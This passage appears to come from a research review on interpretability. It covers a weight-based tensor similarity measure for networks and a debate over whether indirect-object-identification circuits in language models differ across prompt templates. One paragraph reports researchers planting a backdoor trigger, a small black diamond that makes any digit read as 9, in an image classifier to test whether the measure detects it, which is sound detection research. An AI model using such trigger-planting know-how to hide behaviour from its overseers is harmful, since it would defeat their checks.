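The product ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but calculating it requires no inputs. The similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For example, a network that computes x₁x₂ has a similarity of 1 with one that computes x₂x₁ using swapped weights, even though their weights differ. The first network's similarity with one that computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

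Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to read any digit as a 9 if the picture contained a small black diamond. This worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images remained at 81%. For each similarity measure, they took the average similarity between versions of the network from the same period, either before or after this training, and subtracted the average similarity between versions from different periods. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on ordinary images, 0.15 for raw weights, and 0.24 for tensor similarity, or 0.43 when tensor similarity was restricted to the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that test requires already knowing about the diamond.

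The measure also tracked a classifier learning and forgetting digits, a small network learning modular addition, and a two-layer language model during training. Each of these tests compared stages of a single training run. Comparing separately trained networks would have better tested the measure's main advantage, which is that it can detect the same function in networks with unrelated weights.

The measure also doesn't yet apply to most published circuits, since standard transformers don't consist of polynomials. It is narrower than interpretive equivalence, because two networks that sort a list in different ways but always give the same output would have a similarity of 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest applying the measure to individual paths through a network, which could reveal such differences, but they haven't tried this on a transformer.

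### Do templates use different mechanisms?

These results don't necessarily contradict Franco and colleagues' finding that different IOI templates have different circuits, because the two groups changed different things. Franco and colleagues varied the sentence pattern, including the order of the names, so the model may have needed a different computation to find the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the words within a fixed pattern. Circuits could be interchangeable across word frequencies but not across templates.

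Franco and colleagues traced circuits for individual prompts in three models and examined the signals that pass between heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's group didn't run one template's circuit on another template's prompts, so it hasn't shown that its circuits are functionally different. Bayat Makou's group did run such tests across word frequencies, with repeated extractions and a positive control, but didn't trace the signals inside individual heads. The closest they came to changing the template was removing the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts in Pythia-160m. The circuits for the long and short prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.539 and a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. Because the copying rule was the same in both, this result is weak evidence about templates that put the relevant names in a different order.

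*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested whether circuits transfer across rewordings and found mixed results, with transfer failing in both directions for a few pairs of variants. These failures make it unlikely that circuit differences between templates are always harmless, but they don't show how often the differences reflect separate mechanisms.

Both findings could be true of the same prompts. A name mover head might receive a different kind of signal in each template, yet write the selected name to the output in the same form. Each template's circuit might then work on the other's prompts, and swapping activations near the output would also succeed. A researcher could detect the difference by taking the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers in one template and inserting it in the other. If the name movers then output the name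 that the inserted signal should point to, the two templates would represent the choice in the same way. If they output a name at random, or the signal had no effect, the templates would represent the choice differently, even though every transfer test had succeeded.
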